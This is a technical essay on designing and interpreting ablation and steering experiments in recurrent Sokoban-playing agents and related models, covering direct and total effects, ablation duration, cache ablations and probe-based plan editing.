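The third row resembles a chain of steps in which one error ruins the answer. Liang and colleagues describe their networks roughly this way on very long problems, where later passes seldom corrected an error. If each step fails with probability *h*, the chance that all *K* succeed is $(1-h)^K$.

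Computing the Shapley value exactly takes a run for every subset of ticks, which means 8 runs for three ticks and 1,048,576 for twenty. With twenty ticks, a researcher would have to sample removal orders at random. Reporting the drops by the number of ticks already removed is more informative than reporting only their Shapley average, because readers can then see the redundancy.

### Direct and total effects

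*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies two measures from causal inference to language models, which can partly compensate for an ablated layer. The total effect is the change in the output when the intervention can spread through everything downstream. The direct effect is the change when every other variable is held at its value from the undisturbed run, so that only the immediate connection to the output can carry the intervention.

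McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model of self-repair in which the output is *y* = *x* + *f*. Normally *x* is 1 and *f* is 0. If someone sets *x* to 0, *f* switches to 1, so *y* stays at 1 and the total effect is zero. If someone also holds *f* at 0, *y* drops to 0, so the direct effect is 1.

A second version gives the same two numbers for another reason. Here *f* is always −*x*, so it cancels *x* and the output *y* is 0. Setting *x* to 0 leaves *y* at 0, so the total effect is again 0. If *f* is also held at −1, *y* drops to −1, so the direct effect is again 1. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. The Sokoban agent does something similar when it deletes a completed move from its plan. A direct effect without a total effect therefore does not prove self-repair. The researcher also has to check whether the component's contribution reached the undisturbed output.

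A strict direct effect is rarely informative in the DRC, because only the top layer's output at the last tick feeds the action head. If the researcher ablates a bottom-layer channel at the first tick and holds everything else at its recorded values, the ablation can't affect the next move, so the direct effect is zero whatever the channel does. Blocking only the rewriting of C is a compromise, because it closes one route to recovery and still lets the rest of the network carry C's influence.

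A total effect cannot always be inferred from shorter steps. Even if C at tick 4 affects D at tick 5, and D at tick 5 affects the push, C may not affect the push. Mueller explains why with an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, if D becomes active only because C is missing, ablating C can change D without changing the push.

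Mueller cites conditions by Joseph Halpern that rule this out. The middle variable has to lie on every path from the first variable to the last, and the first has to be able to set the middle one to any of its values. Within one environment step, the whole hidden state at tick 5 meets the first condition. But one channel at tick 4 can't set the whole hidden state to any value, so the second condition fails and the researcher still has to measure the effect from end to end.

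### When a later state is both effect and cause

Epidemiologists met a version of this problem in treatments given over many months. Suppose a doctor adjusts a patient's dose at every visit according to blood pressure. Blood pressure at the second visit depends on the first dose, but it also affects the second dose and the risk of a heart attack. If the analyst compares only patients with equal blood pressure, the comparison misses part of the first dose's benefit. If the analyst ignores blood pressure, the second dose may look harmful because sicker patients received more of it.

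James Robins addressed this in 1986 with the g-formula. For two doses $a_1$ and $a_2$, with blood pressure *l* between them, the average outcome under a fixed course of treatment is

$$E[Y_{a_1a_2}] = \sum_l E[Y\mid a_1,l,a_2]\;P(l\mid a_1)$$

The formula weights each blood pressure by how often it occurs after the first dose, so it keeps the effect of that dose on blood pressure. It requires data on everything that influences both the later dose and the outcome.

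VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2017), in *Mediation analysis with time varying exposures and mediators*, extend this to the question of how much of an effect passes through another variable that also changes over time, called the mediator. For an ablation study, the translation could be:

- The exposure is whether the researcher ablates C at each tick.
- The mediator is a backup channel.
- The variable in between is the rest of the hidden state, including the parts that react to the ablation.
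- The outcome is the readout.

A "natural" indirect effect depends on what would happen if C were intact but the backup behaved as though C were missing. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain that patient data can't in general determine such an effect when an earlier exposure affects a variable that influences both the later mediator and the outcome. They propose an "interventional" effect instead, in which each person's mediator value is drawn at random from people with the same background characteristics and a given exposure history.

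A researcher with a neural network doesn't face the same obstacle, because they can run the same agent on the same board with the same random seed twice, once with C ablated and once without, and copy the backup's activity from one run to the other. Drawing that activity at random from other boards would be worse, because it would install the plan for a different level. If the background characteristics include the board, the starting state and the seed, only one value can be drawn, so the natural and interventional effects are the same.

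Running the ablated agent on many levels also serves the same purpose as the g-formula, since every run generates its own later states. But the comparison becomes biased again if the researcher selects runs by what happened after the ablation. In an invented example, half the levels are easy and half are hard. The intact agent solves all the easy levels and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. After an ablation, the plan recovers only on the easy levels, and the agent solves all of these and 40% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The true effect is a drop of 10 percentage points. But if the researcher compares only the runs in which the plan recovered with all the intact runs, the ablated agent appears to do 20 points better. Comparing the ablated and intact runs on the same level avoids this error.

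### Choosing the readout

An agent has far more time to recover from an ablation when the readout is the solve rate than when it is the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues stop an evaluation episode after 120 environment steps, so an ablation at the first tick leaves up to 359 ticks for recovery, compared with two before the first move. Ablating a component could therefore have a large effect on the next move and none on the solve rate, without the results contradicting each other.

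Next-move probabilities suit the claim that the agent needs C at this moment, and they can show that the agent's preference for a move has weakened before the move itself changes. But they are insensitive to damage in distant parts of the plan. If the agent will make a push on its seventh move, the researcher should also measure the probability of that push at the seventh move.

Decoding a plan can reveal distant damage immediately, but a probe may find information that the network can no longer use. In their second looped design, Liang and colleagues took the state for an entity after further passes had changed it. They could still decode the right entity in 96.9% of cases, but when they transplanted this older state to a later position, the network scored only 0.038 on the next step, compared with 0.650 for a fresh copy. A plan that appears intact when decoded might likewise no longer influence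 the agent's moves.

Detours lower the total reward but not the solve rate, as long as the agent still finishes the level. In the version of Sokoban that Taufeeque and colleagues use, finishing a level earns 10 points, each of the four boxes adds 1, and every step subtracts 0.1. An agent that solves a level in 30 steps gets 11 points, and one that solves it but needs ten extra steps to recover its plan gets 10.

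The scoring rule can change the result even when the readout stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a planned box movement and checked whether the agent's action followed. Averaged over cases, it did so 49.3% of the time, which measures how often the agent follows an arbitrary edit. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. This measures how often the agent follows at least one reasonable edit.

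An irreversible push can make it too late to repair the plan long before the episode ends. If the plan recovers one tick after such a push, the recovery curve looks good even though the solve rate falls. Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. They found that without the thinking steps, the agent put the first box on a target about four steps too early. If that push blocks another box, extra ticks afterward can't help.

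Averaging over the whole episode can hide an effect that occurs in only a few steps. Suppose an ablation lowers the solve rate by 50 percentage points when an irreversible push is due in the same environment step, and has no effect otherwise. If one step in twenty includes such a push, the average effect is 2.5 points. Grouping the results by the number of ticks until the next irreversible push would show the full effect.

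Medical trials have a related difficulty when a patient dies before a planned measurement. *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators* (Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that allows for such deaths. In Sokoban, the researcher can record at every step whether a solver still finds a solution. Levels that become unsolvable should stay in the comparison, because dropping them would remove the cases in which the ablation did lasting harm.

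### What null and positive results support

Each of the four effects supports different conclusions, always for the chosen readout and levels:

| Effect | If it is close to zero | If it is clearly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Single-tick | The agent can lose C at tick *k* and still reach the readout unharmed. C may matter at other ticks. | The agent used C at tick *k*, and later ticks didn't fully repair the loss. |
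| Sustained | The agent can do without C throughout these ticks. C may still contribute when it is present. | The rest of the network can't fully replace C over these ticks. |
| Recomputation blocked | What C held at tick *k* was unused, or other components could replace it. | Later computation used what C held at tick *k*. |
| Joint, less the backups alone | C adds nothing once B is gone, unless there are backups that the researcher hasn't named. | C can contribute without B, even if the agent doesn't need C when B is present. |

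A null result is evidence against an effect of a relevant size only if the experiment could have detected one. "No significant drop" on 100 levels is compatible with the tenfold increase in failures in the three-tick example, and a confidence interval shows this.

An ablation can also produce a positive result by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself. This risk grows with the number of channels and ticks ablated, so it is greatest for the joint effect. A researcher who ablates all copies of the downward pushes should check that the agent still plans rightward pushes and still finds its way around walls. Another control is to ablate the same number of channels unrelated to the plan, at the same ticks.

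The results are more informative together than separately. If the single-tick effects are near zero and the sustained effect is large, the agent uses C but can tolerate its absence at any one tick. If the sustained effect is also near zero, but ablating C and the backups together has a larger effect than ablating the backups alone, C and the backups can replace each other. If all the effects are near zero, C may be irrelevant, or the researcher may have missed a backup.

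Some networks recover so little that a single-tick test is enough to find an important component. Liang and colleagues ran one position one pass ahead of the others in their second design, and the damage to later steps persisted after the intervention ended.

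## Choosing how long an ablation lasts

A longer ablation gives the network fewer chances to recover, but it also does more damage unrelated to the component's function. In a hypothetical example, an ablation makes the agent slightly erratic, so that at every environment step it has a 1% chance of making a push that ruins the level, regardless of its plan. Ablating for one step then ruins 1% of levels, ablating throughout a 30-step solution ruins 26%, and ablating throughout a 120-step episode ruins 70%. The rise from 1% to 26% comes entirely from the extra steps of erratic behavior, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the network repairs the loss of an important component when the ablation is short.

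Extending an ablation until the agent fails doesn't remove the confound. For any duration, the researcher needs to know what the ablation removes, what can restore it, and how much other damage the ablation does.

### One tick

Ablating a component for one tick removes only the value it holds at that tick. The network can still recover in every way available to it, including by having the component recompute its value at the next tick. The ablation does little added damage, because a network that tends to settle will soon leave the disturbed state. A clear drop in performance after one ablated tick is therefore more convincing evidence that the component matters than a clear drop after a hundred.

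In DRC(3,3), the effect of an ablation depends on which of the three ticks in an environment step it targets. Zeroing the pooled next-action channels at the third tick, when they hold the chosen move, removes that move, whereas zeroing them at the first tick mostly removes a leftover from the previous move. If the ablation changed 90% of moves at the third tick and none at the other two, a researcher who chose ticks at random would report an effect of 30%, even though the effect at every tick is either 90% or zero.

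### The first tick of every step

Repeating an ablation at the first tick of every environment step interferes with what passes from one step to the next and leaves two ticks without ablation before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in all three layers at once, replacing one quantity at a time with its average. The write term is the product of the gates *i* and *j*.

| Quantity replaced by its average | Role in the update | Drop in performance |
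|---|---|---|
| Forget gate *f* | Sets how much of the old cell state remains | 2.66% ± 0.03% |
| Cell state *c* | Holds each layer's stored values | 21.28% ± 0.04% |
| Output state *h* | Carries values to other layers and to the next tick | 100% |
| Gate *i* or gate *j* | Supplies the new content | 100% each |
| Output gate *o* | Scales the layer's output | 100% |

An average forget gate still carries over the old cell state at an average rate, so the 2.66% measures the benefit of adjusting that rate to the board, not the benefit of keeping old values. The gate also works normally at the second and third ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found one place where forget gates matter, which is in accumulating the next move in the grid-next-action channels. That presumably happens between the ticks of one step, where this ablation doesn't change the gate.

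Replacing the cell state *c* removes all the board-specific information it carried over from the previous step. But the output state *h* remains and shapes the write term, so *c* starts to refill within the same tick. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the information in the cell state isn't relevant to solving most levels. That conclusion holds for an agent whose *h* is intact, but it doesn't show that *c* lacks the plan, since *h* may contain a copy.

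Ablating *c* and *h* together would normally expose such a copy, but it can't here because ablating *h* alone already reduces the solve rate to zero.

### What a 100% drop can show

A solve rate of zero could mean that the agent has lost its memory, that it can no longer compute its next move, or that the ablation's unusual values have broken the network. These causes are hard to tell apart. For example, the gates store nothing between steps, but averaging any one of *i*, *j* and *o* at one tick in three has the same measured effect as averaging *h*, which carries information forward.

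Loss of memory alone probably doesn't explain the zero for *h*. Taufeeque and colleagues give solve rates for a ResNet, which has no hidden state and chooses each move from the current board alone. It solves 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3) and 28.1% for the smaller DRC(1,1). The comparison favours the ResNet, because it learned to work without memory and has 3.07 million parameters against DRC(3,3)'s 1.29 million, according to *Trained learned planners*, the public repository of all three networks' weights. But DRC(3,3) also starts every level with an empty hidden state and usually goes on to solve it. If the ablation only made the agent forget, it would probably still solve at least some easy levels.

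The average values may actively mislead the agent. An average over many boards could leave faint traces of planned pushes on squares where the current board has a wall, and the extension kernels might then spread them. Some further tests could check whether the ablation broke the network:

- **Reset to zero.** Set the whole hidden state to zero before every step instead of averaging it. The network encounters this state at the start of each level, so its solve rate after such resets is a fairer estimate of performance without memory. If it solves 20% of levels this way and none with average values, the averages do additional damage.
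- **Trivial levels.** Test the ablated agent on levels where one push finishes the job. If it fails these too, the ablation has removed more than planning.
- **Partial ablation.** Replace *h* with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average, and raise α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.2, all the information about the board is still there, though slightly weaker. If the agent already fails at that point, it is sensitive to distorted values.
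- **Next-move probabilities.** Measure how much one ablated step changes the next move. Two ablations that change 20% and 90% of moves can both bring the solve rate to zero, and only the earlier readout tells them apart.

Without such tests, the 100% result supports only the claim that the agent can't work with an average *h* at the first tick, and that the two normal ticks that follow don't make up for it. We still don't know whether the agent failed because it lacked a plan.

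### Every tick

Ablating a component at every tick prevents it from recovering, so only other components can compensate. It also causes the most added damage, because the component sends its neighbours the same constant three times per step, up to 360 times in an episode, and their later computations use it.

Taufeeque and colleagues' brief notes on individual channels probably describe ablations of this kind, though the notes don't give a duration. Ablating L1H10, which mainly marks boxes and targets, changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels. The encoder could restore most of this channel from the board at the next tick, so such a large effect suggests that the ablation lasted for whole episodes. A change in behavior doesn't always mean that the agent failed the level, however. Ablating L1H9, a combined path channel that also seems to hold alternative routes, made solutions slightly longer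 on some levels, which wouldn't affect the solve rate.

One way to recognise added damage is to compare the ablated system with one that never had the component. *MetaState* (2026) makes this comparison with diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it over several passes. It adds a small recurrent memory to these models. In one variant, the researchers zero the memory carried over from the previous pass every time.

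With LLaDA, this variant performed much worse than the same model without any added memory, with drops of 15.9 on a set of school mathematics problems and 13.4 on a programming test. Missing memory can't explain why it did worse than a model that never had the memory, so the remaining machinery must have hurt performance. With another model, Dream, the same change had little effect, and the variant still beat the unmodified model on three of four tests. The researchers suggest that Dream keeps its work more coherent from pass to pass without the memory.

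These variants appear to have had their memory zeroed during training as well, so they had a chance to adapt, unlike an agent whose channel is zeroed only after training. Retraining a DRC without one path channel would give it that chance, but its success wouldn't show which channels the original network used, because the retrained network could plan with the others.

### Blocking only what is carried over

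A path channel can hold a planned push because it has kept it from earlier steps or because the network has just computed it again. Zeroing the channel at every tick removes both. To test storage alone, Taufeeque and colleagues used what they call a "single-step cache ablation", which replaces a channel's history with something the network can compute from one observation. For the agent's move at step *t*, it works like this:

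1. Run a copy of the network for one environment step on the observation from step *t* − 1, starting from a hidden state of zeros.
2. Take the chosen channels from the copy's final hidden state, and paste them into the agent's own hidden state. All other channels keep their history.
3. Run the agent on the observation from step *t*, and let it move.

Using the previous observation gives the pasted state the same timing as the agent's own state. The state that normally arrives at step *t* also comes from the board before the last move, and the kernels that delete a completed move act on that older plan.

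On medium levels, the results depended strongly on which channels the researchers replaced. They report a percentage drop "compared to the original network", which probably means a share of the original solve rate but could mean percentage points. The table gives both readings, taking 76.6% as the solve rate of the intact agent:

| Channels replaced | Number | Drop | Still solved, if a share | Still solved, if points |
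|---|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 32% | 19% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 45% | 35% |
| All non-path channels | 37 | 10.5% | 69% | 66% |

"Single-step" in the name could refer to the ablation or to the cache. Taufeeque and colleagues almost certainly applied the ablation at every step. One of their captions describes a network "intervened with single-step cache", so the words seem to refer to the single step of computation that fills the cache. They also write that the ablation removes long-term dependencies, which would soon build up again after one application. The size of the drop also suggests repeated ablation, because one replacement would leave the agent with at least as much of a plan as it has after its first step on a new level, and from there it normally solves three quarters of the levels. Running the published network with one replacement and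 with repeated replacements would show which method they used.

This procedure discards the old value and lets the network rewrite it, which is the reverse of blocking later recomputation. A channel that only describes the current board will look almost the same after the replacement, even if the agent needs it. Non-path channels can therefore be important despite their 10.5%. Ablating one of them, L1H10, changed 18 of 20 levels.

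Replacing the 37 random path channels controls for the number of channels replaced, and shows that this number alone doesn't explain the difference. These channels make up 63% of the path channels, but replacing them causes 72% of the drop that comes from replacing all 59. If any one copy of the plan were enough, the 22 untouched channels should have prevented most of that loss. Perhaps the copies can't substitute for one another because they cover different directions and time ranges. Or the replaced channels, which hold only a short new plan, may contradict the untouched ones and disrupt the competition between directions.

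The 57.6% could be too low as a measure of stored planning, because the non-path channels keep their history and may pass some of it back to the path channels during the three ticks before each move. It could also be too high, because mixing old and new channels could do damage of its own, although the network can produce every pasted value itself. Guez and colleagues also selected the medium levels in a way that favours agents with memory, so the drop would probably be smaller on unfiltered levels.

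### Removing weights

Zeroing a kernel removes a connection between channels without overwriting the values in those channels. The network uses the same kernels at every square and every tick, so the ablation lasts unless the researcher restores the weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues removed the winner-takes-all kernels between "down" and "right" this way, which left both routes active on the level with two equally good ones. The weights suggest that both routes can stay active once the inhibition is gone because, by the end of training, each direction supports itself with an average weight of about 0.5 and inhibits the others with about 0.2.

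This is good evidence that the kernels suppress the losing route, but it comes from one constructed level and measures the plan rather than the solve rate. The agent might still have chosen a single route. The box plan passes to the agent-movement channels through other kernels, and Taufeeque and colleagues observe that some of those kernels' weights help select one path from several parallel ones. This second selection could mask the loss of the first in any behavioural measure.

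The ablation may also have removed more than the competition. Both the turning kernels and the inhibiting weights connect a channel for one direction with a channel for another. If the researchers zeroed whole kernels, the plan also lost its direct way of turning between "down" and "right". This might not show on the test level, because the encoder starts both routes from the box and from the target, and the straight segments can meet at the corner. On a level with several turns, the agent might fail because its plan can't turn, and a researcher could wrongly blame the missing competition. Zeroing only the weights that act within the same square would avoid this.

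Removing the inhibition also puts the rest of the network in conditions it was barely trained for, because the inhibition was fully in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Removing the kernels for only a few ticks at a time would reduce this problem. It could also show when the competition matters, for instance whether the losing route returns if the inhibition stops after the agent has decided.

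### Reversing a value instead of removing it

To test backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative values that normally spread from a blocked square with their absolute values, and checked whether the neighbouring square of the plan still lost activation. The loss stopped in 85.1% ± 5.0% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% ± 3.3% for short-term ones.

Reversing the sign keeps the value at a normal size, which limits the damage from unfamiliar activations, but it adds a positive signal as well as removing the negative one. Suppose a value of −0.6 at the wall contributes −0.3 to its neighbour and another source contributes −0.2, for a total of −0.5. Setting the wall's value to zero leaves a total of −0.2, so the neighbour still weakens. Reversing it to +0.6 brings the total to +0.1, and the weakening stops. The reversal would count as a success even though the wall was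 only part of the cause. Comparing it with setting the value to zero would show how much of the 85.1% depends on the added positive signal.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure for short-term channels to the other uses of negative values there, in the competition between directions and in heuristics that avoid deadlocks. They expect a better score if such cases are left out, but they didn't test this. So in roughly half of the short-term cases, something else could weaken the neighbouring square after the reversal. The agent would then have redundant ways to suppress a path, and a researcher who tested only those cases might conclude that negative values play no part in suppression.

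### Masks and edits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences that this model imagines. The equations in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) show what it carries from one environment step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

Here *h* is the recurrent state, *a* the last action, *x* the new observation, and *z* a compact description of the situation, which the agent samples from a distribution. The agent makes one recurrent update per environment step, so ablating at the first tick of every step is the same as ablating at every tick.

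If a researcher zeroes *h* once, the agent can also recover what it currently sees from the next observation. But if it has to remember something no longer in view, the only possible remaining copy is in the previous *z*, and the information may be permanently lost. A Sokoban agent seldom has this problem because it sees the whole board at every step. When DreamerV3 imagines, it predicts *z* from *h* without an observation (*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, 2026), so it has even less information to recover from.

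*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) studied how the agent stores and uses such memories by intervening on its weights. Sobotka searched for a small subnetwork, or circuit, that could do the task alone, and the agent kept its full performance with as little as 0.16% of its original parameters. Sobotka also used these circuits to edit the agent's behaviour by changing weights, with an average success rate of 90%. The masks that select a circuit and the edits both act whenever the agent uses the weights, so they are sustained interventions. Later steps can't restore the original weights, but the results don't show at which step the agent needs its memory.

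Keeping only the circuit tests whether it is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. The other 99.84% of the parameters could contain a second circuit that works just as well. If the agent still performed as well with the first circuit removed and everything else kept, it would have redundant circuits.

Searching for a mask can also create an ability that the agent didn't have. Sobotka reports that the masks improve undertrained agents, so choosing which weights to keep works partly like further training. Good performance by a masked agent therefore doesn't prove that the original agent relied on the same circuit. The study also concerns memory for goal-directed behaviour, which need not include a sequence of planned moves like the one in the DRC.

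### Matching the option to the claim

| Option | Claim it can support | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | The agent used the component at this tick. | Taking a null result to mean that the agent never needs it. |
| First tick of every step | The agent needs the component's board-specific values at the start of each step. | Ignoring a copy in the other state, or extending the result to later ticks. |
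| Every tick | The rest of the network can't replace the component. | Counting accumulated damage as the loss of its function. |
| Blocking what is carried over | The agent uses information that the component kept from earlier steps. | Calling a component unimportant when the network can recompute it from the board. |
| Removing weights | This connection produces a particular interaction between channels. | Crediting the result to one function of weights that have several. |
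| Reversing a value | The sign of this value affects what happens next to it. | Mistaking the effect of the added signal for that of the removed one. |
| Keeping only a circuit | These weights are enough for the task. | Assuming that the original agent used only these weights. |

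## Steering a plan and why the intervention is repeated

An ablation shows what an agent loses without part of its hidden state. Steering writes a different plan into the hidden state, which should change what the agent does if that state holds its plan. But the network can undo a written plan in the same ways that it restores an erased one, so most steering experiments write the new plan repeatedly. To interpret their success rates, we need to know how often the researchers wrote the plan and when they stopped.

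### Steering along the longer route

Bush and colleagues took their steering vectors from probes, which they trained on an agent of their own that solves 97.3% of unfiltered test levels. For every square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The probe has a weight vector for each answer, multiplies it with the 32 numbers that a layer's cell state holds at the square, and picks the answer with the highest score. To make the agent represent a square as "right", the researchers add the weight vector for "right" to the cell state there:

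$$c'_{x,y} = c_{x,y} + \alpha\,w_{\text{right}}$$

The factor α sets the strength and is 1 in the main experiments.

The experiment uses levels designed with a short way and a long way to the same result. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. Rotation and reflection turned 25 levels of each type into 200. The agent normally takes the short way, and an intervention counts as a success only if the agent solves the level the long way.

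Each intervention has two parts, which last for different periods. The "never" vector goes on the squares of the short route at every environment step of the episode. A direction vector goes on the first square of the long path, or on the box's starting square, until the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. As a control, the researchers used random vectors of about the same length. The table gives the average success rates over five trained and five random probes, with the edit in one layer at a time:

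| Layer | Agent path, trained | Agent path, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Middle | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Top | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly do better, but a random success rate of about 30% is high for vectors that carry no information about the plan. On Agent-Shortcut levels, the standard deviation of the success rate between random probes is 33 to 38 percentage points, so at least one of the five must have worked on more than half of the levels. There are only two routes, and almost any disturbance of the short one may send the agent along the other. The trained agent always makes its highest-scoring move, so a small shift at the fork can decide the whole route.

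### Every step, every tick, or only until the first move

Bush and colleagues' pseudocode repeats the edit at every environment step but doesn't specify the tick. Adding a vector to the cell state after the last tick of one step has the same effect on the next move as adding it before the first tick of the next step, because the network computes nothing in between. Either way, three ticks run on the edited state before the agent moves, whereas an edit between ticks would leave only one or two.

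During those ticks, the other layers' copies of the old plan and the input from the board would counteract a single edit. Repeating the "never" vector keeps suppressing the short route as the network rebuilds it.

Repetition can also make the edit stronger than α suggests. If a fraction *r* of each added vector survives until the next step, the total approaches

$$w\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{w}{1-r}$$

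With *r* = 0.5, the state eventually contains twice the vector, and with *r* = 0.9, ten times. The same α therefore builds up to a larger edit in a network whose state decays slowly. This sum leaves out how the gates respond to the edit, but it shows why strength and duration are hard to separate.

Bush and colleagues varied the steering strength α and found that steering worked less well when α was too low or too high. They also added direction vectors to up to three squares of the long route. Using more squares helped at low strength but hurt at high strength, probably because it pushed the activations further from anything the network had encountered in training.

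Bush and colleagues also tested a version without the "never" vectors, so all steering ended when the agent entered the long path or pushed the box off its first square. Success fell on both types of level, but much more on Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the agent plans its own paths mainly by avoiding certain squares, and relies less on avoidance when planning routes for boxes. The difference might also arise because the agent can turn round after one step along the long path, whereas a box it has pushed may be hard to push back. The first push would then help preserve the steered route even if the network had already erased the edit.

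For a third set of levels, 200 Cutoff levels, the researchers repeated the edit at every tick. In each level, one box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The obvious first push puts the near box on its target, which blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent fails all 200 levels without thinking steps but solves the vast majority with them.

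Here the researchers tried to replace the thinking steps with an edit. They marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto when entering, marked the near box as one to push out of the way, or did both. Each edit stopped as soon as the agent moved the near box. The steered agent solved levels it otherwise failed, although success depended on the layer, the strength and the kind of mark.

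### Agents with one layer, one tick or no memory

Bush and colleagues repeated the shortcut experiments on a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks per environment step, and on a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick. Both run nine layer updates before every move. In the DRC(1,9), steering the agent's path was very successful. Steering the box was somewhat less successful, but still clearly better than with random vectors. In the DRC(9,1), the researchers had to make the vectors four times as strong.

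The copies in other layers explain the difficulty of steering better than the number of ticks between edits does. An edit to the DRC(1,9) changes its only layer, while an edit to one layer of the DRC(9,1) leaves the other eight unchanged. If the number of ticks were the main obstacle, the DRC(1,9) should have been harder to steer, because it has nine ticks to undo an edit and the DRC(9,1) has one. The comparison is rough because the agents also differ in skill, with the DRC(1,9) solving 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) solving 94.2%.

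The same procedure also worked on a 24-block residual network (ResNet) with no recurrence, again with vectors four times as strong. Editing the first layer was very successful on both types of level. This network starts afresh from the board at each environment step, so an edit at one step can affect the next only by changing the board. Repeated steering can therefore take an agent along the long route even if the agent stores no plan between steps. Success with the DRC shows that the edited values influence its moves, but it doesn't show that the written plan lasts in the hidden state.

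### Editing one square on difficult levels

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested steering on FAR.AI's agent, using standard difficult levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change to the state *s* that raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen value α:

$$s' = s + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - s\cdot p)$$

Here *p* is the probe's weight vector for that direction. If α is 30 and the current score is 4, the edit raises the score by 26. If the score is already 35, it stays the same. The intervention also sets the scores for the other answers to zero.

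This kind of edit doesn't build up when repeated, because each repetition adds only what is missing. The amount added at each step could also measure recovery. If the edit had to raise the score by 26 at the first step, 10 at the second and almost nothing at the third, the network would have begun to maintain the new plan itself. If it had to add 26 every time, the network would be erasing the edit between steps.

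With the box-direction probe, this method scored 49.3% on average and 82.5% in the best-case test, which counts success in any of three directions. With the agent-direction probe, it scored only 7.1% and 20.7%, although that probe predicted the agent's future moves fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.3%, compared with 86.4% for the box probe.

The researchers introduced the best-case test because the agent seemed not to follow edits that would lead to deadlocks. For instance, it wouldn't push a box against a wall if it later had to get the box away from that wall. This may well be true, but the higher best-case figures don't establish it, because three attempts could raise them this much even if the failures had nothing to do with deadlocks. Three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in 87% of cases.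 For the agent-direction probe, the same calculation gives 19.8%, close to the measured 20.7%.

The better evidence about recovery comes from after the steering stopped, when the agent usually gave up a worse plan for a better one. This may be because the squares that the researchers hadn't edited still contradicted the edit, or because the network keeps evaluating its plan and rejects the inferior one.

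These explanations predict different results if a researcher writes the complete inferior route into the state. If the agent returned to the better plan because of leftover information, it should now keep the inferior one. If it returned because it recognised the better plan, it should return to it again, at least while the better route is still open.

### Do the scores rise near the output because little time remains?

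Taufeeque and colleagues later edited the path channels directly, without probes. On 10,000 transitions from Boxoban levels, they changed the channels according to their labels and checked whether this could make the agent take any alternative action. This follows the best-case test from 2024, so the box probe's comparable figure is 82.5%, not 49.3%.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
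| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box movement, through the probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, through the probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores come from editing the channels nearest the output. The network has little time to repair these edits, because the grid channels feed the pooled channels shortly before the action head reads them at the last tick. An edit to the box plan must first pass through the agent-movement channels, which gives the network more time to counteract it. This extra time could explain part of the difference between 86.3% and 99.7%.

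Redundancy could also explain it. Each direction has one pooled channel and one grid channel, but three to six channels hold its box movements. An edit that left some of these copies unchanged, or gave one the wrong offset, would be less effective even if the network had no time for repair.

Time alone doesn't explain the agent-movement score. These channels come after the box-movement channels on the way to the action, but score 33 percentage points lower. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they didn't restrict the test to those moments. If the agent were pushing a box on half of its moves, an edit that worked perfectly whenever the channels mattered would still score only about 50%.

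The accuracy of the edit also affects whether steering succeeds. Direct edits to the agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and edits through the agent-direction probe 20.7%, although both were meant to change the same part of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight they give to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe can predict the agent's moves well but be poor at changing them.

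In Bush and colleagues' experiments, the success rate for steering the box rose from 56.2% at the bottom layer of the DRC(3,3) to 80.6% at the top. But the bottom layer comes only two updates before the top layer in a sequence of nine, a small difference in time for such a large difference in success. In the DRC(9,1), steering the box worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. They suggest that several layers hold the box plan but only layer 6 changes it.

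On Cutoff levels, marking the corridor entrance worked very well in the middle layer, while marking the box there did no better than a random vector. In the top layer, marking the box worked much better than marking the entrance. If this difference between layers came from the agent having less time for repair in the top layer, both marks should have worked better there. Bush and colleagues propose instead that the agent detects conflicts between its plans in the middle layer, or between the middle and top layers, and still adjusts box routes in the top layer.

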